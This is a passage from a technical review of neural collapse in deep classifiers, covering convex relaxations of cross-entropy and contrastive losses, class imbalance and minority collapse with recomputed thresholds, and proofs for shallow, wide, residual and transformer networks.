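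Nguyen and colleagues write that the two small classes are much closer together with whole-dataset negatives than with other-class negatives, but these numbers show the opposite. The small classes are 1.45 apart with other-class negatives and 1.56 apart with whole-dataset negatives, a modest difference. The matrices are unlabelled in the paper, but the formula shows that the first of each pair is the other-class case, which matches the order in which the paper describes the two runs.

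Each run of the experiment tests only two numbers, because three unit vectors in a plane have only two independent angles. Using two dimensions also forces the Gram matrix to have a zero eigenvalue. A run with 512-dimensional embeddings would show whether the vectors still end up in a plane when the dimension doesn't force them to.

### Convex forms for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is not convex in the embeddings and weight vectors together. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, solve this by putting both sets of vectors into one Gram matrix. Their model omits the constants b_c. It limits the average squared length of the weight vectors to E_W and that of the embeddings, with every class counted equally, to E_H.

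The new variable X is a 2C × 2C matrix containing all inner products among the C class means and the C weight vectors. One of its blocks holds the products μ_i·w_j, which are the scores. The problem is then to minimise

Σ_c (n_c/N) · loss(scores of μ_c, label c)

where n_c is the size of class c and N the total number of samples. X must be positive semidefinite, its first C diagonal entries may average at most E_H, and its last C may average at most E_W. The loss is convex in the scores, and the scores are entries of X, so the whole problem is convex.

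Fang and colleagues call this a semidefinite relaxation. A relaxation permits more solutions, so its minimum may be lower than the original problem's. Here the two minima are equal if the embeddings have at least 2C dimensions, which follows from comparing solutions in both directions.

For any embeddings and weight vectors that satisfy the limits, replacing each embedding with its class mean raises neither the loss nor the average squared length, by the averaging argument. The class means and weight vectors then give a permitted X whose loss is no higher than the original loss. The minimum of the relaxation is therefore no higher than the minimum of the original problem.

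Conversely, any permitted X gives a solution of the original problem with the same loss. Its matrix square root gives 2C vectors with the required inner products, and these fit in 2C dimensions. The first C serve as class means and the rest as weight vectors, and each sample's embedding is its class mean. The relaxation's minimum is therefore also no lower than the original problem's.

The solution recovered from the best X has a single embedding per class, so it also shows collapse. Fang and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, every solution of the original problem has this form. The size of X does not depend on the number of samples. For CIFAR-10, X is a 20 × 20 matrix with 210 distinct entries, whereas 50,000 embeddings of 512 dimensions have 25.6 million coordinates.

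A second convex form uses the C × N matrix of scores, Z = WH, and applies to the problem with squared-norm penalties. It relies on the nuclear norm ‖Z‖_*, the sum of the singular values of Z. For a given Z, the nuclear norm is the lowest possible value of

(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)/2

over all W and H with WH = Z. For single numbers this is easy to check. If wh = 4, then w = h = 2 gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4, while w = 4 and h = 1 gives 8.5.

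For matrices, let Z = UΛVᵀ be the singular value decomposition. Then

‖Z‖_* = tr(UᵀWHV) ≤ ‖W‖ ‖H‖ ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)/2

and the choice W = UΛ^{1/2}, H = Λ^{1/2}Vᵀ makes all three equal. If the penalties have strengths λ_W and λ_H, the best W and H for a given Z cost √(λ_W λ_H) ‖Z‖_*. The penalised problem therefore has the same minimum as

average loss(Z) + √(λ_W λ_H) ‖Z‖_*

which is convex in Z. This also explains the test for a global minimum described earlier, that the largest singular value of the gradient must be at most √(λ_W λ_H). It is part of the optimality condition for this convex problem.

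The nuclear-norm form shows that C − 1 dimensions are enough. Subtracting each column's average from its entries in Z leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged and cannot raise the nuclear norm. At least one optimal Z therefore has columns that each sum to zero, so its rank is at most C − 1 and its factors W and H fit in that many dimensions.

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) solves the problem explicitly as the penalties approach zero. The scores then grow without limit, and their direction is that of the Z with the smallest nuclear norm for which every correct score exceeds every wrong score by at least 1. For datasets with two class sizes, the paper proves that the only solution has correct scores of 1 − 1/C and wrong scores of −1/C. The class sizes affect only how often each column appears in Z, but this changes the singular value decomposition and therefore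 the positions of the class means and weight vectors.

For the three classes with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the decomposition gives means for the small classes that are 126° apart and each 117° from the mean of the large class. The weight vectors of the small classes are only 113° apart, and each is 123° from that of the large class. With contrastive training, the means of the small classes are 93° or 102° apart. The classes collapse in all these solutions, but unequal class sizes push the means of the small classes further apart than in a simplex under cross-entropy and closer together under contrastive training. The cross-entropy angles apply only in the limit as the penalties approach zero. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that with any fixed penalty the scores have a different pattern, unless the classes are equal in size or there are only two.

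### More classes than the dimensions allow

All these convex forms assume that the embeddings have enough dimensions to produce the Gram matrix that the optimisation returns. If the embeddings have only d < C − 1 dimensions, the Gram matrix must also have rank at most d. This constraint makes the problem non-convex, because the average of two matrices of rank at most d can have rank greater than d.

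With three equal classes on a line, for example, only the four corners of the bulging tetrahedron are permitted. The corner (1, 1, 1) puts all classes together. Each of the other three merges two classes and puts the third opposite them. By symmetry these three corners have the same loss, so the solution is no longer unique. Averaging them gives cosines of −1/3, which no vectors on a line can have. The convex problem still gives a lower bound on the loss, but that bound may be impossible to reach.

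The proof that contrastive losses favour collapse has the same problem. The proof lengthens short class means by raising diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, which can increase its rank. Nguyen and colleagues leave open the case of fewer than C − 1 dimensions.

More is known about cross-entropy. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies embeddings and weight vectors of length 1, with scores divided by a temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the best weight vectors form a "softmax code", which maximises the smallest distance from any vector to the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex set that contains them). With enough dimensions, the softmax code is the simplex. The paper also proves that, under further technical conditions, every embedding coincides with the weight vector of its class, so the classes collapse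 even when there are too few dimensions for a simplex.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 with only ten embedding dimensions on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. At low temperatures, the pseudoinverse measure of within-class spread approached zero. The measure is more informative here than usual because a hundred class means normally span all ten dimensions, so it counts spread in every direction.

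The points of a softmax code are not all equally far apart, so it also matters which class occupies which point, unlike in a simplex, where every assignment is equivalent. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to occupy neighbouring points, and forcing a different assignment produced worse models. The best class means for a real network therefore depend on the content of the images as well as on the best arrangement of points.

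Exact solutions are known for a limited range of class counts. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) find all softmax codes for d + 2 to 2d classes in d dimensions. These are exactly the arrangements in which no two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, and each embedding again coincides with its class's weight vector. Many arrangements qualify. For example, six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron in three of the dimensions and an opposite pair in the fourth, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes.

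These two arrangements tie only in the limit of zero temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the tetrahedron with the pair has a cross-entropy loss of 0.000124 and the triangles have 0.000137. At a temperature of 1, the triangles have the lower loss, 0.936 compared with 0.937. Alcala and colleagues prove that the best arrangement changes with temperature in this way for any number of classes from d + 2 to 2d − 2. With 2d − 1 or 2d classes, the same softmax code is best at low and high temperatures. With enough dimensions and equal classes, the simplex is best at every temperature.

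Language models are far outside this range. The models Wu and Papyan trained had more than 28 classes per dimension. For more than 2d classes, the general form of softmax codes is known only in the plane, where they are regular polygons. Lu and Steinerberger's result for a growing number of classes describes the overall distribution of the points but not the position of any particular class.

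## Classes of unequal size

Real datasets are rarely balanced. According to Fang and colleagues, the largest categories in Places2, a collection of scene photographs, have about eight times as many images as the smallest. In OntoNotes, a corpus for labelling parts of speech, the ratio can exceed one hundred. In the unconstrained features model, classes of every size still collapse to their means, but the means no longer form a simplex. If the sizes are unequal enough, the means of several small classes can merge.

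As the averaging argument predicts, collapse also occurs in networks trained on unequal classes. Hong and Ling trained VGG11, VGG13 and ResNet-18 on versions of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three class sizes, ranging from 3,000 to 5,000 images in one version and from 1,000 to 5,000 in the other. After 1,000 epochs, the logarithm of the pseudoinverse measure was near −10 in almost every case (a value of about 0.00005 if the logarithm is natural), but only about −6 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10. The training included a direct penalty on the last-layer embeddings, which the model assumes but ordinary training lacks.

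### Lengths and angles under cross-entropy

Thrampoulidis and colleagues give formulas for the case where half the classes are large, half are small, and the penalties approach zero. Let R be the imbalance ratio, the size of a large class divided by the size of a small one, and let s = √((R + 1)/2). The cosine between the weight vectors of two small classes is then

(s − 2)/(C − 2 + s)

The inner products for the embeddings lead to the same formula for the class means, with 1/s in place of s. When R = 1, both cosines equal −1/(C − 1), as in a simplex. As R grows, the angles between the weight vectors of the small classes shrink, while the angles between their class means grow slightly. The table gives values for ten classes.

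| Imbalance ratio R | Angle between small-class weight vectors | Angle between small-class means | Weight vector length, large ÷ small | Class mean length, small ÷ large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4° | 96.4° | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 88.1° | 100.8° | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 70.2° | 103.2° | 2.40 | 2.94 |
| 10,000 | 29.2° | 104.3° | 3.33 | 9.23 |

The lengths differ because the penalty includes the weight vector of a class once but includes an embedding for every sample. Suppose a class of n samples must have a fixed score w·h, with w and h parallel. The penalty ‖w‖² + n‖h‖² is smallest when ‖w‖ = √n ‖h‖, so a larger class has a longer weight vector and shorter embeddings for the same score.

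The angle between the small-class weight vectors narrows because they share a component that grows with R. For a fixed number of samples per small class, the distance between these vectors does not change with R. Every correct score still exceeds every wrong score by the same margin, so a small angle does not by itself mean that a network confuses the classes.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared these predictions with ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks trained for 350 epochs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ratios R up to 100. Both the weight vectors and the class means moved towards the predicted arrangement during training and ended closer to it than to a simplex. The agreement was worse at R = 100, and worse for the class means than for the weight vectors. The penalties may be partly responsible, because in numerical solutions of the model the arrangement approached its zero-penalty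 limit more slowly when R was larger.

More data can reduce the effect of imbalance on the scores. Hong and Ling prove that if R stays fixed and the penalties shrink in proportion to 1/N, the scores approach the simplex pattern, with relative errors of order 1/log N. The lengths and angles of the weight vectors and class means still depend on R, because the formula Hong and Ling give for recovering these vectors from the scores includes the class sizes. This contradicts their statement that the vectors approach a simplex too.

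### Why non-negative embeddings give right angles

A ReLU at the end of the encoder makes the best arrangement of class means under a contrastive loss independent of class sizes. When positives come from the same class, the loss depends on μ_i·μ_j − ‖μ_i‖² for each pair of different classes. The ReLU keeps every coordinate nonnegative, so μ_i·μ_j is at least 0. No mean is longer than 1, so the difference is at least −1. Perpendicular class means of length 1 reach this minimum for every pair at once. Class sizes only change the weight of each pair in the average loss, so this arrangement is best for any class sizes.

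Nguyen and colleagues prove this for their whole family of losses and give the minimum loss as ψ(−1, …, −1). That value is correct when the negatives come only from other classes. If the negatives are drawn from the whole dataset, some share the anchor's class and contribute 0 instead of −1, so the minimum is higher.

If we subtract the plain average of C perpendicular unit vectors from each of them, the resulting vectors have pairwise cosines of −1/(C − 1), as in the simplex. NC2 therefore still holds after centring, as long as the average counts every class equally.

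Dang, Tran Huu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for cross-entropy in *Neural collapse for cross-entropy class-imbalanced learning with unconstrained ReLU features model*. Each class collapses to its mean, and the class means are perpendicular, but their lengths depend on the class sizes.

### Minority collapse under cross-entropy

Fang and colleagues predicted minority collapse from their convex problem before looking for it in networks. They solved the problem numerically for ten classes of two sizes, with R the ratio of the larger size to the smaller. The angles between the small-class weight vectors shrank as R increased and reached zero at a finite R. They proved only that the differences between these vectors vanish as R tends to infinity.

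Once the weight vectors of the small classes coincide, the model gives those classes equal probabilities for every input. It can no longer classify all the training images correctly, although the average loss may remain low because the small classes contribute so few samples. The usual measures of collapse do not detect this problem, because the within-class spread can be zero while the large classes keep the between-class spread above zero.

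The network experiments used VGG and ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three, five or seven large classes out of ten. Each large class kept all its training images, 6,000 in Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The small-class weight vectors merged once the imbalance ratio R was large enough, and stronger weight decay made them merge at a lower R. For ResNet-18 with seven large classes, the average cosine between these vectors reached 1 at R = 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, where each small class has two images, and at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, where each has one. These imbalances are much more extreme than those in Places2 or OntoNotes.

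With stronger penalties, far milder imbalance is enough. Hong and Ling found the exact threshold for the penalised problem with two class sizes. If each small class has n_B of the N samples, the small classes merge when

√(λ_W λ_H) > √n_B/N

This formula follows from the earlier test for a global minimum, which limits the largest singular value of the gradient to √(λ_W λ_H). Suppose the small classes have merged and therefore receive equal probabilities. The part of the gradient that would separate them then consists of n_B identical columns for each small class, and its singular value is √n_B/N. If √(λ_W λ_H) is larger than this value, separating the small classes would increase the penalties by more than it reduces the loss.

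Adding samples to the large classes raises N but not n_B, so it can cause merging even though the small classes keep all their samples. The loss is an average over all samples, so each small class contributes less to it as N grows. If the penalties shrink in proportion to 1/N, adding samples to the large classes does not cause merging. This explains an apparent disagreement with Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who sum the loss over samples and find no merging at any finite ratio when the penalty is weak.

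Small-class means can move apart in one analysis and merge in another, depending on whether the classes' weight vectors coincide. With weak penalties, the weight vectors never quite coincide, and the embeddings spread out because the remaining differences can be used to lower the loss. If the weight vectors coincide, the loss is the same function of the embedding for every small class, so the same embedding is best for all of them in the penalised problem.

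Hong and Ling tested the threshold with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using five large classes of 500 images and five small classes of 100. The network's predictions for the small classes merged at √(λ_W λ_H) = 0.0033, as the formula predicts. In another test, they held √(λ_W λ_H) at 0.005 and enlarged the large classes. The small classes merged when the large ones reached about 300 images, again as predicted. The size ratio was only 3, but the penalty was heavy, at half the strength that would shrink ten balanced classes of 100 images to zero.

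The experiments matched the model closely by design, with a penalty on the embeddings and no ordinary weight decay. Even so, the theory was less accurate about the point where all classes merge. With three large and seven small classes, it predicted that they would merge at 0.0102, but in the network they merged between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

### Minority collapse under contrastive losses

Nguyen and colleagues prove that contrastive losses can also merge small classes. They consider one large class and at least two small classes of equal size. The trade-off is the same as in the earlier three-class example: merging the small classes allows greater separation from the large class but reduces the separation between the small ones. They bound both effects and find a threshold for the large class's share of the data above which the first effect must outweigh the second. For InfoNCE, a share of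 0.9292 is sufficient with whole-dataset negatives, and 0.9438 with other-class negatives, regardless of the number of classes or negatives.

One step in the derivation of 0.9292 is wrong. It requires that, with probability at least one half, at least half of an anchor's negatives come from the small classes, which cannot be true when the large class has 93% of the data. The conclusion still holds, because an exact calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a lower threshold.

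Take three classes and many negatives. Let p be the share of the large class, a its cosine with each small class, and b = 2a² − 1 the cosine between the small classes. With whole-dataset negatives the loss is

p log( 1 + p + (1 − p)e^{a−1} ) + (1 − p) log( 1 + p e^{a−1} + ½(1 − p)(1 + e^{b−1}) )

The small classes merge opposite the large one when a = −1 and b = 1. The loss is convex in a, for the same reason as when the large class had half the data, so its minimum on the interval from −1 to 1 is at a = −1 exactly when its slope there is not negative.

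At a = −1, b falls four times as fast as a rises. Dividing the slope by 1 − p gives the condition

p e⁻²/(1 + p + (1 − p)e⁻²) + (p e⁻² − 2(1 − p))/(2 − p + p e⁻²) ≥ 0

The left-hand side increases with p and reaches zero at p = 0.9002. For other-class negatives, the same steps give

p e⁻²/(1 + e⁻²) + (1 − p)(p e⁻² − 2(1 − p))/(1 + p e⁻²) ≥ 0

which holds from p = 0.7511 upwards. Merging thus starts at a lower share with other-class negatives, the reverse of the order that the two sufficient conditions suggest. All the negatives for a large-class anchor then come from the small classes, so the loss pushes harder on the angle between large and small.

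The threshold of 0.9002 is the same for any number of small classes. With more of them, b changes more slowly near a = −1, but a small-class anchor has more negatives from other small classes, and the two effects cancel. The other-class threshold falls slightly, towards 0.730. Using fewer negatives lowers the whole-dataset threshold, to 0.807 for a single negative. By Jensen's inequality, the slope at a = −1 is at least as high with a finite number of negatives as in the limit, so a share of 0.9002 is always enough.

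Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 experiment, again with 512 negatives, on 2,700 images from one class and 150 from each of two others, so the large class made up 90% of the data. When the negatives came only from other classes, the network's cosines were −1.0000 between the large class and each small class and 1.0000 between the two small classes. When the negatives came from the whole dataset, the cosines were −0.9997 and 0.9999.

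The other-class result matches the calculation, since a share of 0.9 is far above the threshold of 0.751. The whole-dataset run is almost exactly at its threshold, which is about 0.90005 for 512 negatives. In the limit of many negatives, the best arrangement at a share of 0.9 leaves the small-class means 3° apart, but its loss is only 0.000000006 lower than with full merging, a difference too small to detect in an ordinary training run. A share of 0.8 would be a better test, because the calculation then predicts merging with other-class negatives and a 60° angle between the small-class means with whole-dataset negatives.

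These thresholds also depend heavily on the temperature, which is 1 in the theorem and the experiment. At a temperature of 0.1, which Graf and colleagues used, e⁻² becomes e⁻²⁰ in the conditions above. The three-class threshold for other-class negatives rises to about 0.99997, and the one for whole-dataset negatives is within two billionths of 1. With a share of 0.9 and whole-dataset negatives, the small classes would be 109° apart, close to the 120° of a simplex. At a low temperature, the loss falls so quickly with distance that pushing the large class further away reduces it very little, while placing two small classes close together still increases it substantially. Exact merging is therefore unlikely to be the optimum in contrastive training at low temperatures, even on very unequal data.

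### Remedies

A common remedy is oversampling, which repeats the images of small classes during training. In the model of Fang and colleagues, repeating each image w times has the same effect on the solution as having w times as many images. Setting w to R, the ratio of large-class to small-class size, therefore restores the simplex. In the networks they trained, the angles between small-class weight vectors also widened as w increased.

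The effect on test accuracy was measured on Fashion-MNIST at R = 1,000, with 6,000 images in each large class and six in each small one.

| Network | Large classes | Small-class accuracy, original | Small-class accuracy, oversampled | Overall accuracy, original | Overall accuracy, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 58.3% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% | 57.6% | 76.2% |
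| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each oversampled figure is the best test result among rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, where 1 means no oversampling. The best rate was never 1,000, although that rate equalises the classes and should restore the simplex. Better angles between classes are evidently not enough to produce the best test results, perhaps because a thousand copies of six images contain no more information than the six originals. Hong and Ling suggest using their threshold to choose an oversampling rate just high enough to prevent merging.

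*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* proposes another remedy: fixing the linear layer as a simplex before training, so that the weight vectors of small classes cannot merge. In the unconstrained features model, the class means then also form a simplex, whatever the class sizes. With the weights fixed, each embedding is optimised separately, so the number of other samples in its class does not affect it. Because the simplex is symmetric, the best embedding for each class points along its weight vector and has the same length for every class.

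Hong and Ling cite two studies in which networks with the linear layer fixed as a simplex performed about as well as networks that learned the layer. These results are evidence that fixing the layer does little harm, but not that it improves accuracy on small classes.

A ReLU also prevents merging under a contrastive loss, but it raises the minimum loss. For three classes with a large-class share of 0.9 and many negatives from other classes, the lowest loss without a ReLU is 0.131, and the two small classes coincide, so they cannot be told apart. With a ReLU, the lowest loss is 0.313, and all three classes are at right angles to one another.

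## From free embeddings to real networks

The proofs about free embeddings use the class labels but not the images. Randomly shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10 would still leave 5,000 images in each class, so the theorems would give the same minimum loss and the same collapsed arrangement. In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling (2024) object that free embeddings have "nothing to do with the alignment of training data and labels". In their view, the unconstrained features model describes an optimisation problem and leaves out how the data affect collapse.

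The model predicts collapse even with random labels, and large networks did collapse with them in the experiment described earlier. But the model cannot explain why networks take longer to fit random labels, or why some combinations of network and dataset never come close to collapse.

The model's penalty on the embeddings may also be unrealistic. The weights needed to produce a given set of embeddings depend on the inputs and on the layers in between, so an arrangement with a low penalty for free embeddings could have a high one in a real network. Several groups have therefore added some or all of the network back to the model.

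### When a shallow network can collapse

Hong and Ling study a network with one layer of ReLU units, which turns the input into an embedding, and a linear layer, which computes the scores. They keep the direct penalty on the embeddings, so the only new restriction is that the network must be able to produce the embeddings.

With a ReLU and balanced classes, the best class means are perpendicular. Two vectors without negative coordinates are perpendicular only if no coordinate is positive in both, so each unit can respond to at most one class. Exact collapse therefore requires, for each class k, a weight vector β with

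β·x = 1 for every training input x in class k

β·x ≤ 0 for every training input x in the other classes

Adding units does not make these conditions easier to satisfy. They fail if the classes are not linearly separable. They also fail, except by coincidence, if a class has more samples than the inputs have dimensions, because the first line then has more equations than unknowns. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and each class has 5,000 images, so a two-layer network of any width almost certainly cannot collapse exactly on the full dataset. But if all the training inputs are linearly independent, a suitable β exists for every class, whatever the labels.

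Between these extremes, the number of dimensions needed for collapse depends on the structure of the data. Hong and Ling draw n inputs per class from C Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. When the clouds are tight compared with the distances between them, slightly more than n dimensions are enough. When the clouds overlap completely, so that the labels are effectively random, d has to be about (C + 1)n/2.

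A rough count gives the same threshold. The n equations use up n dimensions, leaving d − n in which to satisfy (C − 1)n inequalities. Random inequalities of this kind usually have a common solution if their number is less than twice the number of dimensions. In numerical tests with two classes of 300 samples and a weak signal, solutions began to appear at about 450 dimensions, as predicted.

Training does not always find a collapsed solution, even when one exists. Hong and Ling trained two-layer networks on two clouds for 100,000 epochs. With tight clouds, the pseudoinverse measure fell below 0.0001 at every dimension except the lowest. With wide clouds, it stayed roughly constant as the dimension increased, even where collapse was the global minimum.

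A third layer removes most of the dependence on the data. If no two of the N training inputs are parallel, and the first layer has random weights and a width of at least order N log N, then its outputs are linearly independent with high probability. The other two layers can then collapse the classes under any labelling. For wide enough networks, random labels therefore do not change the form of the minimum, as the free-embedding model predicts.

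These theorems describe global minima but not how training reaches them. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) addresses training for orthogonally separable data, in which inputs of the same class have positive inner products and inputs of different classes do not. This is a strong condition, and raw photographs violate it because their pixel values are never negative, so two images of different classes almost always have a positive inner product.

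### Batch normalisation in place of a penalty

Ordinary weight decay can limit the length of the embeddings if the network uses batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer shifts and rescales each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch, then multiplies it by a trainable factor γ_k. If this layer comes just before the linear layer and adds no trainable offset, the average squared length of the embeddings is exactly the sum of the γ_k². Weight decay on these factors therefore limits this average, whatever the earlier layers do.

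Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, study networks whose penalised cross-entropy loss is within ε of its minimum. They adapt Lu and Steinerberger's proof, which relies on Jensen's inequality. For a strongly convex function, the two sides of that inequality can be nearly equal only if most of the values are close to their average. Most embeddings of a class must therefore point in similar directions when the loss is near its minimum.

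If λ is the strength of the weight decay, the average cosine between embeddings of the same class is, for at least a share 1 − δ of the classes, no less than

1 − ((C − 1)/C) √(128 ρ ε (1 − δ)/δ), with ρ = (Ce/λ)^(κC)

Here κ is a small constant whose value Pan and Cao do not give. The bound tightens as the loss approaches its minimum or as weight decay increases, but it is very loose. With ten classes, λ = 0.0005 and κ = 0.1, the loss would have to be within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its minimum to guarantee a cosine of 0.9 for nine of the classes.

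High cosine similarity is also a weaker condition than collapse, since embeddings can point in the same direction and still differ in length. The theorem assumes a nearly minimal loss but does not establish that a network can reach it.

In most of Pan and Cao's experiments with VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, batch normalisation raised the cosine similarity of embeddings within classes. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet with a thousand classes, stronger weight decay made the VGG embeddings more similar within classes but also more similar between classes, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

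### A proof for a whole network under gradient descent

In *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) study gradient descent on all of a network's weights, with weight decay and squared-error loss. They prove that the within-class spread becomes small if the network ends in at least two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them.

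Let V and W be the weight matrices of the last two layers, so that V produces the embedding and W produces the scores. With very small steps, the loss changes WᵀW and VVᵀ by exactly the same amount, and weight decay shrinks both at the same rate. Their difference therefore obeys

d/dt (WᵀW − VVᵀ) = −2λ(WᵀW − VVᵀ)

and fades as exp(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

Once the two matrices are equal, V can produce embeddings only in directions that W uses. If the network also fits the labels, all samples of a class have nearly the same scores. Only one embedding in those directions gives those scores, so the embeddings of the class must nearly coincide.

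In the earlier example with a vertical gap, W has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the only non-zero entry of WᵀW is 2, for the horizontal direction. If VVᵀ equals WᵀW, the second row of V is zero and every embedding has a vertical coordinate of 0. The gap disappears although the loss never acted on it. In the free-embedding model, removing such a gap required a direct penalty on the embeddings.

In the theorem, training has a fast phase, in which the network fits the labels, followed by a slow phase, in which weight decay balances the linear layers. When the decay strength and learning rate are both 0.001, reducing the imbalance a thousandfold takes about 3.5 million steps.

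Several of the assumptions are far from normal practice. The first layer needs at least as many units as training samples, which means at least 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. The activation function must be smooth with a positive slope everywhere, which excludes ReLU, and the initial weights must satisfy a special condition.

Standard classifiers also end in one linear layer instead of two. Jacot and colleagues varied the number of final linear layers from one to five in a fully connected network on MNIST, and from one to six in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The within-class measure changed little, so the second linear layer may matter more for the proof than for collapse. With more linear layers, the class means became closer to orthogonal, as another part of the theory predicts.

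### Deep residual networks and transformers

Súkeník and colleagues (2025) show that the regularization penalty for producing the embeddings can vanish in very deep ResNets and transformers. The blocks of these networks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose L blocks each multiply a number by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight, and together they must multiply it by e, about 2.72. With one block, x must be 1.72, and its square is 2.95. With ten blocks, each x is only 0.105, and the squares add up to 0.11. With a hundred blocks, they add up to 0.01. A deep network can therefore move an embedding a long way with almost no weight decay penalty.

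For general data, the proof constructs a network in which each successive group of blocks moves one training sample along a smooth path to its best position. As the depth L grows, the lowest possible loss approaches that of a free-embedding model in which normalisation fixes the length of every embedding. For balanced classes, that model's minimum is fully collapsed under both cross-entropy and squared error. Every global minimum of a deep enough network is therefore nearly collapsed, and its distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L.

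The construction needs an extra step for transformers because, when their weights are very small, attention averages over the preceding tokens, which could make different contexts look alike. The embedding layer and the first block therefore encode each context distinctly.

The theorem requires identical inputs to have the same label, but it does not require inputs of the same class to be similar. Random labels on distinct images therefore lead to collapse here too.

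The construction moves one sample at a time, so it would need more than 50,000 blocks for CIFAR-10. Real networks can move many samples at once, and Súkeník and colleagues found that collapse already strengthened with depth between 2 and 34 blocks, where the trace ratio fell roughly as a power of the depth.

The weight-decay argument fails for the many networks whose blocks contain two weight matrices. In the example, each block would multiply by 1 + x², so x has to be about 1/√L, and the sum of the squared weights is roughly the same at any depth. The theorem covers such networks only if the weight decay on the blocks becomes weaker as depth increases. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which the best networks under constant weight decay do not approach collapse, however deep they are.

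### How classes tighten from layer to layer

Within a single network, classes contract mainly in the late layers. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) measured the within-class share of the total variance, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_T), at every layer of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

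The share declined with depth, and from some layer onwards it stayed below about 0.2. Rangamani and colleagues call these layers collapsed, but a share of 0.2 corresponds to a trace ratio of 0.25, which is 25 times Rupa's stricter threshold. Still, assigning each input to the nearest class mean in the first of these layers was as accurate as using the full network. The class means came close to a simplex only in the deepest layers.

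In the collapsed layers of the fully connected and residual networks, the C largest singular values of each weight matrix were nearly equal and much larger than the rest. The corresponding input directions overlapped strongly with the directions in which the class means differ. Such a layer preserves differences between classes and shrinks most other differences, which suggests how the contraction happens.

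### The average gradient outer product

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, propose an explanation for this pattern in the weights. For a layer with input x, the average gradient outer product is

M = average of J Jᵀ over the training samples

where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to x. M is large in directions where a small change in x has a strong effect on the outputs, and zero in directions where it has none. Earlier work had found that WᵀW, computed from the layer's weight matrix W, is often close to proportional to M. Such a layer stretches the directions that matter for the outputs and shrinks the others.

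For a linear predictor f(x) = βᵀx, M equals ββᵀ. If the predictor fits the labels exactly, multiplying a sample x with label y by M gives ββᵀx = βy, which is the same vector for every sample in the class. In the example with the vertical gap, β = (1, 0), and M maps both (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) to (1, 0).

Beaglehole and colleagues tested the idea with Deep Recursive Feature Machines, which build a network without backpropagation. At each layer, the method fits a kernel predictor (a standard nonlinear regression model), computes M from it, and multiplies the data by the square root of M. It then applies an untrained, random nonlinear map.

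On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training data had almost collapsed after 18 layers. All the improvement in the within-class measure came from multiplying by the square root of M, and the random map made the measure worse. For high-dimensional data and nearly linear kernels, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that each layer reduces the distance from collapse by at least a constant factor, until only a small error remains. They cite He and Su (2022), who measured a similar exponential decline across the layers of trained networks.

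Beaglehole and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in ordinary networks using the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ. U only rotates the data, which leaves the trace ratio unchanged, so a layer can lower the ratio only through SVᵀ or its nonlinearity. They examined five fully connected layers in a network trained on MNIST and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, both starting from small weights. Most of the reduction in the ratio came from SVᵀ. At the end of training, the cosine between WᵀW and M, treated as vectors, averaged 0.74 in both networks.

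The first measurement is good evidence that most of the tightening happens in the linear part of each layer. The link to gradients depends on the second, which is harder to interpret. Beaglehole and colleagues compare 0.74 with about 0.04 for unrelated random vectors, but this baseline is too low because W appears in both matrices being compared. By the chain rule, M = WᵀKW, where K is the average gradient outer product with respect to Wx. A rough calculation with a random 512 × 512 weight matrix and a K with ten equally strong directions already gives a cosine of about 0.2.

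A value of 0.74 is still much higher than that. But the weights help determine the gradients, so a correlation at the end of training cannot show that the gradients shaped the weights. In experiments with Deep Recursive Feature Machines, multiplying by the square root of M does cause collapse, but these machines learn differently from an ordinary network.

### Low-rank solutions

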